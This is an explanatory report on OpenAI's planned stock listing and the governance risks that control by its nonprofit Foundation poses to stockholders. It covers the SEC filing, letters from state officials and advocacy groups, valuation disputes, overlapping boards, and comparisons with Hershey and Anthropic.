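On June 8, 2026, OpenAI said it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the first formal step toward selling shares to the public. It had not decided on the timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff the company would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). By September Altman was calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). In November Brockman said OpenAI would be ready in 2027 and, when asked whether it could list that year, said yes (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

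A company going public has to list the main risks to its stockholders in its registration statement, and OpenAI's will almost certainly have to cover nonprofit control. But a company can keep its draft confidential until 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. OpenAI had apparently not published its draft by early December 2026, so outsiders could not yet read how its lawyers describe the risk that the Foundation might act against stockholders' interests.

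Two groups have asked the SEC to make sure that the disclosure is complete. In May, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, and nine other state attorneys general wrote to the SEC's chairman about Altman's personal investments in companies that do business with OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026), their letter was about conflicts of interest, not the nonprofit. They also wrote that state pension funds would probably be "forced buyers" of the stock, since many of them hold funds that have to own every large listed company. Members of those pension funds could not decline to invest, as a venture fund that disliked OpenAI's terms in 2024 could.

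The other letter, which dealt directly with nonprofit control, came from EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations. Aguilar and Bracy, who belong to it, want the SEC to pause the offering or attach conditions until OpenAI has fully disclosed its governance risks. They argue that a charity legally bound to put its mission ahead of the share price will eventually come into conflict with stockholders, and that small investors will pay for it. The coalition had campaigned to protect the charity, so stockholders are probably not its main concern, but it describes the same risk that late-stage investors complained about.

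Aguilar and Bracy add that no independent appraiser confirmed that the Foundation got fair value in 2025, so a court or regulator might order OpenAI to give it more stock. If the Foundation's stake rose from 26 to 31 percent, every other holder's stake would shrink by almost 7 percent. This looks unlikely, because Jennings's office hired the investment bank Moelis to analyze the transaction and the Foundation's directors had their own financial advisers. But neither state announced a valuation, and California relied expressly on information from OpenAI. The dismissal of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 removed one threat to the recapitalization but did not settle whether the price was fair.

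They also contrast OpenAI with Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, where no charity controls the board. The contrast with Anthropic is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation and has a trust that can elect directors. Investors who want shares in a leading AI laboratory with an ordinary board have fewer alternatives than OpenAI's lawyers implied in 2025.

Investors have bought stock in charity-controlled companies before. A charitable trust has controlled the chocolate maker Hershey for about a century, and the public has been able to buy the stock for most of that time. In 2002 the trust tried to sell the company, but Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop the sale, and the trust turned down a $12.5 billion offer from Wrigley. Hershey's other stockholders lost a large premium for reasons that had nothing to do with the business. OpenAI's stockholders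 would run a similar risk, and the charity could also stop a product.

### Almost identical boards

Many of the Foundation's critics have the opposite worry, that its control is only nominal. When the recapitalization closed, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so Foundation directors who used their power to dismiss the company's directors would mostly be dismissing themselves. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* called the two boards virtually identical and described the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman.

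OpenAI responds that shared directors prevent "fragmented governance". The attorneys general accepted most of the overlap, but required annual training on the two sets of duties and, within a year, a second director who would serve only the Foundation. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to that position on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Two of the Foundation's 11 directors are now independent of the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's first year under the agreement, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent".

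The law professor Maroussia Lévesque compared the structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a November 2026 report for the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. Lévesque found that the structures differ but that all three companies end up resolving conflicts between mission and money in favor of money. If that is right, investors have little to fear from the Foundation. The conclusion is sweeping, and the two delays that Kolter described count somewhat against it. Outsiders also see the products a company releases far more easily than the ones its directors hold back.

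A weak Foundation would still not put investors in charge. Not For Private Gain argues in a footnote that if most of the Foundation's directors are loyal to the company, their power to appoint the company's board mainly protects them from large stockholders such as Microsoft. They could ignore the mission, and investors would still find it almost impossible to remove them.
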